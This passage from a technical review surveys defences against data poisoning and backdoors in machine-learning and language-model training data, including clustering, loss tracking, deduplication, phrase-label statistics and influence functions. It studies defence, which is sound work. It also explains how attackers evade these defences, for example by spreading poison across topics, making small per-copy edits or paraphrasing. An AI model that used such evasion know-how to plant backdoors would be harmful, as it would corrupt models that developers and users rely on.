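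Whitening does not help if the poison has no distinct direction. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied SPECTRE to attacks on distilled datasets, which replace a full training set with a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poison in a dataset of house numbers but not in CIFAR-10, and its accuracy never exceeded 50% on a third dataset.

Tang and colleagues designed an attack, called a source-specific backdoor, that makes the clusters less distinct. They added the trigger to images from one class and changed their labels, then added it to a few images from other classes, called cover images, and left those labels correct. The model had to learn that the trigger changes the label only for images from the first class, so the representation of a poisoned image depended on its ordinary content as well as the trigger. With 2.1% of the training data altered, the trigger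 worked on 97% of images from the chosen class and 12% of images from the others.

Their defence, SCAn, uses information from all the classes to examine each one. It treats the representation of an image in class t as

r = μ_t + e,

where μ_t is the identity of the class, such as a particular person's face, and e is variation due to things like pose and lighting. SCAn assumes that e has the same distribution in every class, so it can estimate this distribution from the whole dataset. It then tests whether two identities explain the images in a class much better than one. A small gap between two groups can be significant if it lies in a direction in which pose and lighting hardly ever vary. The assumption suits faces and traffic signs better than classes that vary in different ways. SCAn also needs some clean data, and Tang and colleagues tried amounts from 10% of the training set down to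 1%.

Researchers now use these four methods mainly as baselines for newer ones. They all assume that most examples in a class are clean and that enough are poisoned to form a group or a direction in the model's representations. They also need class labels and a model already trained on the suspect data.

### Following the loss during training

Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), reviewed earlier detection methods for companies that collect and sell training data. They found that most methods need a reserve of clean data, and that how well nearly all of them work depends on the poison rate and the type of trigger. SCAn, for example, fails when the trigger varies from image to image. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE do badly against source-specific backdoors. Gao and colleagues list SPECTRE among the methods that need clean data,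 although its robust estimate is meant to remove that need.

Gao and colleagues' own method, Telltale, clusters examples by how the model learns them. After each pass through the data, the defender records the model's loss on every example, which measures how wrong its answer is. Telltale keeps only the losses recorded after the model has largely finished learning, compresses each example's sequence of losses and applies a Fourier transform, which describes the sequence by the speed and size of its fluctuations. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then looks for dense groups. DBSCAN can return a single cluster when the dataset is clean, whereas k-means flagged 51% of a clean dataset when Gao and colleagues used it instead.

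The experiments compared Telltale with two methods from 2023, ASSET and CT, which both train a model to exaggerate the difference between clean and poisoned examples. Both had access to clean data, while Telltale had none. The table gives recall on CIFAR-10, with the false positive rate in brackets. The Narcissus attack keeps labels correct and optimises the trigger so that very few poisoned images are enough.

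| Method | Narcissus, 0.05% poison | Source-specific backdoor, 2% poison | Clean dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 90.7% (1.5%) | 73.4% (37.5%) | – (37.0%) |
| CT | 12.0% (8.3%) | 96.8% (2.4%) | – (6.6%) |
| Telltale | 95.5% (0.6%) | 97.6% (0.5%) | – (1.2%) |

The Narcissus result is impressive because only 25 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, and Telltale found about 24 of them. But it also flagged about 300 clean images, a false positive rate of 0.6%, so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned.

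Telltale doesn't use class labels, so Gao and colleagues could also test it on a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. It found all the poisoned images, with a false positive rate of 0.04%, though the attacker had labelled them all with the same age, 50. On two sets of short texts, its recall was 95% and 99%. All these models were trained on their data many times. Developers usually train large language models on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so Telltale would have almost no sequence of losses to analyse for that text.

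### Several attacks at once

A dataset from the open web may contain poison from several attackers. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) used seven attacks at once to poison about 8% of the images in CIFAR-10 in total. The model trained on this data learned all seven attacks to some extent and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images.

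When each attack was used alone, spectral signatures reduced the average attack success rate from 79% to 22%. When all seven were used together, they reduced it only from 81% to 46%. For one attack, which blends a faint pattern of dimples into each image, spectral signatures cut the success rate to 2% when the attack was used alone but left it at 99.8% when the other six were present. Activation clustering did not help against the combined attacks, which still had an average success rate of 83%.

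Alex and colleagues blame the methods' assumptions. When several attacks have the same target class, that class contains three or more groups, so splitting it in two no longer separates clean examples from poisoned ones. Similarly, the top singular vector may point towards one attack and not another. An attacker could exploit this by planting conspicuous poison as a decoy, although the experiment did not test this.

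An alternative defense, BaDLoss, compares each example's sequence of losses with those of 250 examples known to be clean. It removes the 40% of training examples that differ most from their nearest clean examples. The average success rate of the seven attacks fell to 8%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. On ImageNet, with five attacks and a total poison rate of 0.28%, average success fell from 89% to 16%.

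Most of the images BaDLoss removes are clean, since only 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned. In the traffic-sign data, it removed 26% of the clean images in the largest classes but 53% in the smallest, probably because the model learns rare classes more erratically. In a language corpus, it could similarly remove a larger share of the clean text in minority languages or on specialised subjects.

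### Starting from known poison

Clean examples tell a defender what is normal, but a few confirmed poisoned examples also show what to look for. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a detector for CIFAR-10 from only 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. They first trained a separate model on a different set of photographs to place similar images close together. SAGE uses this model to compare every suspect image i with each verified image j, and calculates

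ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ).

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. This gives a weighted vote among the 22 images, and SAGE removes image i if at least half of the weighted vote is for poison. SAGE doesn't require the defender to train a model on the suspect data or the poison to form its own cluster.

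Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on attacks without a trigger, which make a model misclassify one particular image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every CIFAR-10 setting while removing at most 2% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but removing them still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

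They then tested it and older defences against four backdoor attacks that keep labels correct, with 10% of the target class poisoned. The three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison by how much each contributes to the backdoor. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
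| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

SAGE was the most consistent of the three, but a backdoor that works 27% to 46% of the time is still a serious problem.

The first two poisoned images are hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this type. If 1% of the data were poisoned, an inspector with that miss rate would have to look at about 1,400 images to find two, and would mistake about 12 other poisoned images for clean ones. SAGE therefore seems most useful after an incident, when investigators already have examples of the attack and want to find the rest.

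### When poison is rare

The results for Narcissus suggest that cluster methods work poorly when few images are poisoned. Han and colleagues poisoned 500 images, and activation clustering cut the attack's success rate to 4%. Alex and colleagues poisoned 25, and the attack still worked 91% of the time after activation clustering. The two experiments used different models, so the number of images may not explain the whole difference. But k-means is unlikely to put 25 images in their own cluster when it can divide 5,000 by some larger difference, such as background colour.

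Class labels let the defender test each class separately, so the poison makes up a larger share of the images being tested. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images added to one class are 1% of the dataset but 9% of that class. By Tran and colleagues' formula, the average representation of the poisoned images then has to be only about 8σ from that of the clean images, compared with 24σ if the whole dataset were tested together. σ would also be larger without labels, because images vary more across classes than within one.

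### Text without classes

Language models usually learn to write free text, which has no classes. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that write one-sentence summaries of computer programs. The trigger was a harmless change to the program, and every poisoned example had the same false summary. Without a defence, the backdoor always worked, even at a poison rate of 1%.

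The best settings depended on the poison rate, which a defender would not normally know. At 1%, the attack worked 98% of the time on average when the defender scored examples using the top one to three singular vectors, but only 11% of the time with 10 or more. This fits the theory, since a small amount of poison adds little variance and its direction may rank low among the singular vectors. At 5% and 10%, using fewer vectors was slightly better, but the attack still worked at least 76% of the time on average.

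More poison was harder to remove. Le and colleagues always deleted 10% or 15% of the data, however much was poisoned. Poisoning 1% of the data is enough for the attack to work, so when 10% is poisoned, a filter has to catch more than nine-tenths of the poison to make any difference. This may also explain why, at the two higher poison rates, recall (the share of poison caught) was almost unrelated to the attack's success after filtering. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor of the attack's success.

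In a smaller test on a more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poison rate, the three types of trigger still worked 12.5%, 50% and 100% of the time under improved settings. These figures are so round that the test probably used very few inputs. The shared summary also made the poison more uniform than it needed to be. Clustering methods failed on the Phantom Transfer dataset, where the poisoned answers have no common output or trigger, although that dataset also lacked a clean majority.

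Poisoned documents are even harder to detect in pretraining data. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, Tran and colleagues' formula requires a separation of about 1,500σ. The formula is conservative, so a smaller separation might be enough. But even if the defender whitened the data perfectly and represented each document by 4,000 numbers, chance variation would hide any extra variance below about √(4,000/100,000,000) = 0.006, by the same reasoning as in the statistical theory. The 250 documents would exceed this threshold only if they lay about 50 standard deviations from the centre in a shared direction. An ordinary document's total distance from the centre, across all directions, is only about 63 standard deviations. Gibberish after a fixed trigger might be that unusual, but Hu and colleagues' technical notes probably would not be.

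A defender could make up for the missing classes by first grouping documents by topic. With 10,000 groups of 10,000 documents each, 250 poisoned documents on one topic would be 2.5% of their group, which is within the range where these methods have worked. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the poisoned documents over many topics, so that hardly any group contained more than one of them. This would work well for a simple trigger, which can follow any ordinary text, but would be harder for a backdoor meant to activate on a particular theme.

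## Counts of duplicates and repeated phrases in text corpora

Unlike most clustering methods, counting repeated text needs no trained model, so a developer can do it on a whole pretraining corpus before training starts. Many developers already do part of this work when they remove duplicates to save training time and make models less likely to memorise text.

### Finding copies

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Consider two sentences:

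- The clinic opens at nine and closes at five on weekdays.
- The clinic opens at ten and closes at five on weekdays.

Each sentence has nine 3-grams, from "the clinic opens" to "five on weekdays". The changed word appears in three of them, so the sentences share the other six. Comparing hashes of whole documents would miss the resemblance, because changing even one character gives a different hash.

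A suffix array finds passages that documents share. The defender joins all the documents into one long text and alphabetically sorts its suffixes, which are the stretches of text from each starting point to the end. If two documents contain "and closes at five on weekdays", the suffixes that start with that phrase end up next to each other. A single pass down the sorted list therefore finds every repeated passage without comparing every pair of documents. Researchers usually ignore short matches; for example, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, required a match of at least 50 tokens.

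MinHash looks for documents that are similar as wholes. It estimates the Jaccard index J, which is the number of n-grams two documents share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together. For the clinic sentences, J is 6/12, or 0.5. A hash function puts all n-grams in a random order, and the defender notes which of each document's n-grams comes first. The chance that two documents have the same first n-gram is exactly J, so repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature that reflects its similarity to others. To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the software splits them into r groups of b values and considers only pairs that agree on a whole group. The chance that it considers a given pair is

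1 − (1 − J^b)^r.

Lee and colleagues used b = 20 and r = 450, which gives a 99.5% chance of considering a pair when J is 0.8 and a 0.04% chance when J is 0.5. Settings that need less computation miss more similar pairs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, used b = 8 and r = 8, which gives a 77% chance when J is 0.8.

Changing one word in a long document barely lowers J. On a 500-word page, the change alters five of the 496 5-grams, and J is still 0.98. But the sentence "On weekdays the clinic is open from nine to five" means the same as the first sentence above and shares no 3-gram with it, so J is 0.

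### How much ordinary text repeats

Detecting planted copies requires distinguishing them from the duplicates already in a corpus. Lee and colleagues examined C4, a collection of about 360 million web pages whose makers had already removed duplicate paragraphs. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times. About 3% of the pages had a near-duplicate, as did 13.6% of the articles in a news dataset and 0.4% of English Wikipedia pages. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933. Much of the near-duplicate text was computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates.

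Other corpora contain far more repeated text. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) analysed ten corpora and found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a text corpus, and LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions, were exact duplicates. A notice asking forum visitors to register appeared 1.8 million times in a third corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, reports discarding 66% of documents as exact copies and then 24% of the rest as near-duplicates.

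Repetition by itself is a poor sign of poison. A rule that flagged every duplicated document would flag over 400 million documents in RedPajama. Checking the most frequent phrases first would not help much either. In the web text that *The Pile* (2021) examined, each of the 1,000 most common 13-grams occurred at least 20,000 times, and many were rows of punctuation or standard text from forum software. A phrase planted 250 times would rank far below these. It would be easier to notice in a small, carefully chosen collection such as *Wieszcz-XIX*, where removing duplicates cut the corpus by only 0.225%.

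Simple counts sometimes reveal text produced in bulk. Elazar and colleagues plotted the lengths of the documents in C4 and looked for lengths that were much more common than neighbouring ones. C4 has no exact duplicates, but at these lengths they found thousands of pages made from the same templates, including pages from a phone-number directory. They also found many pages that shuffled the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. None of this was an attack on a language model, but the counts exposed a pattern in one operator's pages that can't be seen in any single page.

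### Searching for text from a known campaign

A defender who already has a suspicious phrase can use an index of the corpus to count how often it appears. *Infini-gram* (2024) built suffix arrays for 5 trillion tokens of text and could count the occurrences of a phrase in one large corpus in under 20 milliseconds on average, but the index takes up several times as much storage as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index that is 44% of the size of the text but slower to search. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and counting a 1,000-character passage took 8 to 25 seconds. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open corpora, would take 1,200 machine-days.

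Xu and colleagues used the index to look for benchmark questions that had leaked into web crawls. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar index to match a model's output with its training text. Both tools depend on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming a program's variables breaks it into short fragments that match many unrelated documents, and the true source no longer ranks first.

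In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for Chinese state propaganda in 189.5 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open corpus. They compared the documents' 5-word sequences with those in text that the state coordinates, including scripted news articles and material from an official Communist Party study app. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 0 for documents with no sequence in common and 1 for documents that use the same sequences in the same proportions. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, 1.64% of the documents matched (about 3.1 million), as did 24% of those with certain keywords about Party meetings. The low threshold catches partial copies, but it may also catch independent articles that quote official statements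 at length.

Searching by web address is simpler when the defender knows which sites a campaign uses. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that copy posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels. Nelly P. counted 15 million of its articles on 88 sites in 47 languages (*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) found about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). DFRLab considers the network almost certainly an attempt to influence language models. Nelly P. notes that some researchers think chatbots cite such sites because little credible information exists on niche topics, not because of deliberate manipulation.

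A page's presence in Common Crawl's web archive does not guarantee that it will affect a model. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the opening of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT, the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab attributes the RT result to the repeated archiving, but a popular article is also likely to have been quoted elsewhere.

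Deduplicating within each crawl often leaves copies from different dates. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state-media articles from the FineWeb corpora, but only 58 million would remain if they removed duplicates across the whole collection. They also found that, among state-media pages in English, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steep rise after mid-2024 happened mainly because independent outlets blocked crawlers, but a defender comparing successive crawls might easily have mistaken it for a coordinated campaign.

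### Linking a phrase to a label

Without a known campaign to search for, a defender can look for phrases that go with a particular outcome. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset have the label "positive". Some phrase occurs in 50 reviews, and 49 of them are positive. If the phrase had nothing to do with the label, about 25 would be. With n occurrences, an observed share p̂ and a base rate p₀, the difference in standard deviations is

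z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = (0.98 − 0.5) / √(0.25/50) ≈ 6.8.

Every one of these reviews can read normally and have a label that suits it.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed this test to find accidental shortcuts in datasets, not poison. They argue that for tasks that require understanding language, no single word should predict the label, since even "amazing" can appear in a bad review. They applied the test to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Many of its 28,000 words were linked to a label, including "for", "to" and "near".

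Their explanation is that the people who write examples have slight biases. Suppose that when a writer comes up with a negative example containing a certain word, they discard it with probability r and try again. The share of the word's examples that are positive then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which is 52.6% when r is 0.1. With 100 occurrences this gives z = 0.5, which is too small to detect, but with 10,000 it gives z = 5.3. The test therefore flags more harmless words in a larger dataset.

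### Testing millions of phrases

A defender who does not know the trigger has to test every phrase, and some will have high scores by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. The table applies this correction with the overall chance kept at 5%. The last column shows how many times a phrase must occur, always with the same label, to be flagged when half of all examples have that label.

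| Phrases tested | z needed | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 28,000 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 25 |
| 100 million | 6.1 | 31 |
| 40 billion | 7.0 | 40 |

The web text that *The Pile* examined contains about 40 billion different 13-grams. The phrase with z = 6.8 easily passes the significance test when a million phrases are tested, but narrowly fails when 40 billion are. It fails because the formula treats the count as normally distributed. The exact probability of 49 or more positives out of 50 is about 1 in 22 trillion, so 40 billion tests would produce such a result by chance in only about one of every 550 datasets.

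With rare labels, the formula errs in the other direction. If 1% of examples have a label and a phrase occurs twice, both times with that label, z is 14, yet the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 10,000. Among millions of such phrases, it would happen hundreds of times. A defender should use exact probabilities or ignore rare phrases.

The correction addresses only false alarms caused by chance, and most have other causes. For example, "one of the best films" would occur almost entirely in positive reviews even in unpoisoned data. *CKBP v2* (2023) ran Gardner and colleagues' test on an unpoisoned dataset of common-sense statements, and 83 of its 3,852 words passed the corrected threshold.

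### Detecting backdoors with the test

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, use the test to filter data. They calculate a z-score for each pair of word and label, then delete the examples that contain a pair with an extreme score. Their cutoff is about 18 standard deviations from the average z-score, which most ordinary associations do not reach. A second version applies the test to grammatical structures instead of words.

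The experiments used four text datasets with 20% poisoned examples. One attack used a few rare words as its trigger, and another used an inserted sentence. The word filter caught every poisoned example from both attacks in all four datasets. It deleted at most 3.6% of the clean data when the trigger was rare words. When the trigger was a sentence, it deleted almost a quarter of the clean film reviews, probably because the sentence contained words that genuine reviews also use.

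The third attack had no fixed trigger words. It rewrote each poisoned example to fit a set sentence structure. This made some words unusually common, so the word filter still caught at least 98.8% of the poisoned examples in three datasets. The table compares the word filter with two methods that use a model's representations, on a dataset of 100,000 question-and-sentence pairs. One of these methods, DAN, compares each example with clean ones.

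| Poison rate | Poison missed by activation clustering | Poison missed by DAN | Poison missed by word filter | Attack success after word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 71.8% | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.8% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 24.7% | 40.2% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 19.6% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded 87% to 99% of the time. The word filter worked at low poison rates, where the other two methods missed most of the poison, because a thousand poisoned examples can be enough to detect by counting words even when they are too few to form a cluster. But at the 1% rate, it also deleted 20.6% of the clean examples, so fewer than one in 20 of the examples it deleted were poisoned.

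The filter did worst on a dataset of news articles. Using words and grammar together, it removed about 93% of the 21,600 articles poisoned by the rewriting attack. The roughly 1,550 that remained were enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time.

The high cutoff would also hide a smaller attack. When half the examples have the target label, a phrase that occurs n times, always with that label, has z = √n. Even if the z-scores of ordinary words varied no more than chance predicts, the phrase would have to occur 324 times to reach 18. The phrase that occurs 50 times would be missed, although its link to the label is far stronger than chance explains. The datasets He and colleagues tested each had at least several hundred poisoned examples at the rates they report in detail, so their results provide little evidence about attacks with 50.

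Pretraining text has no labels, but a defender could test whether one phrase tends to follow another. In Hu and colleagues' technical notes, for example, a command follows a type of file path. The main obstacle, as in other searches for combinations, is computing power, because a million phrases form about 500 billion pairs.

### What deduplication does to poison

Deduplication works well against an attacker who posts the same document many times. If it reduces 250 identical documents to one, a backdoor that needs hundreds of examples should fail. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested deduplication on a collection that a model searches when answering questions, not on training data. Removing duplicates sharply weakened an attack that used identical images but had no effect on one that used varied images.

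Small changes to each copy may be enough to evade deduplication. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that writers plant a distinctive passage many times in their work so they can later show that a model was trained on it, and acknowledges that deduplication could remove the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with ten planted copies of a passage, each with four tokens changed. A test for memorisation of the passage scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for exact copies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the changes were spread evenly, no two copies shared 50 consecutive tokens, so a suffix-array filter like that of Lee and colleagues would miss them. These experiments measured memorisation, and a backdoor might respond differently to such changes.

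Poisoned documents can also share too little text to count as duplicates. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that "duplicate" can mean a copied document, a copy with a different header, or an original page that contains a copied passage. A page with a planted comment is the last kind. Graf and colleagues, whose comments averaged 37.5 words on otherwise different pages, found that removing duplicate documents had no effect on how many comments survived. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted share only a short trigger. A defender could notice that the trigger is new to the crawl, but the name of a new product would look the same.

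*FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates but records the group's size, so that developers can train more often on text that many sites copied. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) does the same for Portuguese and caps the weight of very large groups, which are usually spam or boilerplate. An attacker whose text forms a moderately large group could regain some of the influence that deduplication removed. But a defender could use the recorded sizes to look for groups that grew suddenly or whose copies come from recently registered sites. Pipelines that delete the copies without recording group sizes lose this evidence.

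Paraphrasing defeats n-gram methods more thoroughly, as the third clinic sentence shows, and a language model can do it easily. Some developers therefore compare meanings. In the method SemDeDup, as *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes it, a small model turns each document into a representation, k-means groups these into clusters, and the developer removes documents that are very close to another in the same cluster. Together with MinHash, this removed about 80% of a collection of web pages about manufacturing, which shows that much honest text is similar in meaning. A strict similarity threshold would miss loose paraphrases, but relaxing it would cause two independent reports of the same event to be treated as copies. *SemHash-LLM* (2026) adds that the amount of computation is hard to control across billions of documents.

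Comparing meanings also works only if the poisoned examples have similar meanings. The answers in *Phantom Transfer*, which largely passed word-frequency filters, cover thousands of unrelated topics. A campaign that promotes one claim can vary its documents less, because each one has to make that claim. Some developers now have language models rewrite their training data. When Graf and colleagues did this to planted text, the rewriting removed gibberish triggers but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

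## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

If an attacker rewords a false claim in every document, few phrases repeat often enough for counting to detect them, but each document still trains the model to make the claim. A defender who has seen the model make the claim can look for the training examples that made it more likely. This search can find examples that share no text, as long as they had a similar effect on the model.

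### The influence of one example

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to delete the example, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take far too long. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It gives the rate at which the model's loss on a test case would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

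For a training example z and a test case z_test, the influence is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which describes how that loss changes with each of the model's parameters. ∇L(z_test) is the corresponding gradient for the test case. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss hardly rises, because one example can move the parameters further in those directions. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient. A negative influence therefore means that extra weight on the training example would lower the loss on the test case.

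Deleting an example changes its weight by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the loss on the test case should change by about −I/n. Suppose a model is the average of 100 numbers, the average is 0, and the loss is half the squared error. One number is 10, and the test case is 5. The two gradients are −10 and −5 and H is 1, so I is −50. The formula predicts that deleting the 10 will raise the test loss by 0.5, and the true increase is 0.51.

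Koh and Liang made the same comparison for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They deleted, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest influence on one misclassified digit, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. The theory assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks don't meet these assumptions, but the estimates were still informative for a small one.

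The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never compute it in full. They approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient. This is much faster, but the defender has to choose a test case before starting.

### Adding up a group's influence

A defender can estimate how deleting a group of training examples would change the loss on a test case by summing the influences of the group's members. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared this sum with actual retraining on five datasets. For each dataset, the paper tested 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Many of the groups consisted of similar examples, which should make the estimate as bad as possible. The sums still ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation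 of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true effects, but they were often far from the actual size of the effect and usually too small.

A simple backdoor shows how large the gap can be. Suppose 100 poisoned examples contain a trigger that appears nowhere else, and a linear model learns a weight w for the trigger. The poisoned examples pull w towards 1, while a penalty as strong as one example pulls it towards 0. Training minimises

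½ · 100(1 − w)² + ½w²,

which gives w = 100/101, or about 0.99. Deleting one poisoned example lowers w by only about 0.0001, because the other 99 still teach the model the same thing. The sum of all 100 influences predicts a fall of about 0.01. But deleting all 100 examples lowers w from 0.99 to 0, so the sum is 101 times too small.

Koh and colleagues derive this factor for a group of m identical examples:

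effect of deleting the group ≈ sum of influences / (1 − mh).

Here h measures how much one copy determines the model's answer to that example. In the backdoor, h is 1/101 and m is 100, so the denominator is also 1/101. The denominator is close to zero whenever few other examples constrain the model in the same direction, and an attacker creates this situation by choosing a rare trigger. When Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of their images, the same effect reduced the measured strength of the trigger almost to zero.

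The factor can differ greatly between groups, so even the ranking may be wrong. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the sums barely correlated with a more accurate estimate, and other data in which some sums had the wrong sign. They experimented only with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and didn't test whether the good correlations extend to neural networks.

Summing influence also works for existing groups, such as all the examples from one contributor. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, each worker's summed influence correlated with the effect of removing their examples (0.77 to 0.86). The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence. A defender who knows who supplied each example could therefore rank contributors by their effect on a suspicious answer instead of by how many examples they supplied.

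### Finding an attack's target

Poisoned examples can also have low influence scores because the model has learned them too well. An example's gradient shrinks as the model's loss on it falls, and a trigger makes poisoned examples easy to learn. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) demonstrated this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The trained model classified every new zero as an airplane, while a model trained without the 150 zeros performed close to chance. Yet none of four standard influence methods consistently ranked the planted zeros among the five most influential training images for a new zero.

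Their solution is to keep the direction of each gradient and discard its length. They save the model at several points during training and calculate, up to a constant,

GAS(z, z_test) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(z_test)).

gₜ(z) is the gradient of z at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. This score, short for gradient aggregated similarity, consistently put the planted zeros at the top.

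Hammoudeh and Lowd then used it to identify an attacker's target. A retailer might poison a spam filter so that it blocks a competitor's emails, and the filter's owner would not know which emails to check. For an ordinary email, the scores of all the training examples roughly follow a normal distribution. For a targeted email, the poisoned examples form a separate bump at the upper end. The defender standardises the scores for each test case, using the median and a measure of spread that outliers can't distort, and records the κ-th largest score. It takes a group of at least κ training examples to raise this value, so a few odd ones cannot do so on their own. The test case with the highest value is the most likely target.

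To remove the attack, the defender deletes the training examples with the most extreme scores for that target, retrains the model, and repeats this until the model no longer gives the attacker's answer. The table shows the results for four attacks when Hammoudeh and Lowd started from a known target.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
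| Burst of noise before spoken digits | 300 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Faint patterns in photographs | 150 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Reworded film-review sentences | 50 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Altered photographs with correct labels | 50 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The attack's success on the chosen target always falls to zero, because the deletions continue until it does. Other inputs with the same trigger give better evidence. The attack's success on these fell from 100% to 4.7% for the spoken digits and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the patterned photographs.

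Finding the target worked almost perfectly for the first three attacks. For the altered photographs, the true target usually ranked first. When the attacker also tried to keep the poison's influence low, the target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28.

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to fail if there are fewer than κ poisoned examples, if poison makes up about 10% of the data and so no longer looks unusual, or if the poisoned examples are no more influential than clean ones. The main *Phantom Transfer* datasets were entirely poisoned, and each answer probably contributed only a little, so there might be no separate bump. The defender's test cases must also include a target. For a backdoor, that means an input with the trigger, which the defender may not have until the attacker uses it.

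### From one error back to the poison

When an attacker uses a backdoor, the misclassified input gives the defender evidence that was not available for screening before training. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from one such input and search for the training examples responsible. They first tried ordinary influence functions, but precision and recall were both below 69% on a CIFAR-10 backdoor, and on ImageNet the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect and therefore test clusters of examples instead of single ones.

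For each training example, the method calculates a gradient that shows how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example. K-means then splits the examples into two clusters by these gradients. The method makes the model forget one cluster by fine-tuning it to give every label equal probability on that cluster while still answering correctly on the rest. If the model is at least as confident in the attacker's label as before, the cluster is clean and the method sets it aside. It then splits the remaining data and repeats the process until it cannot clear any more.

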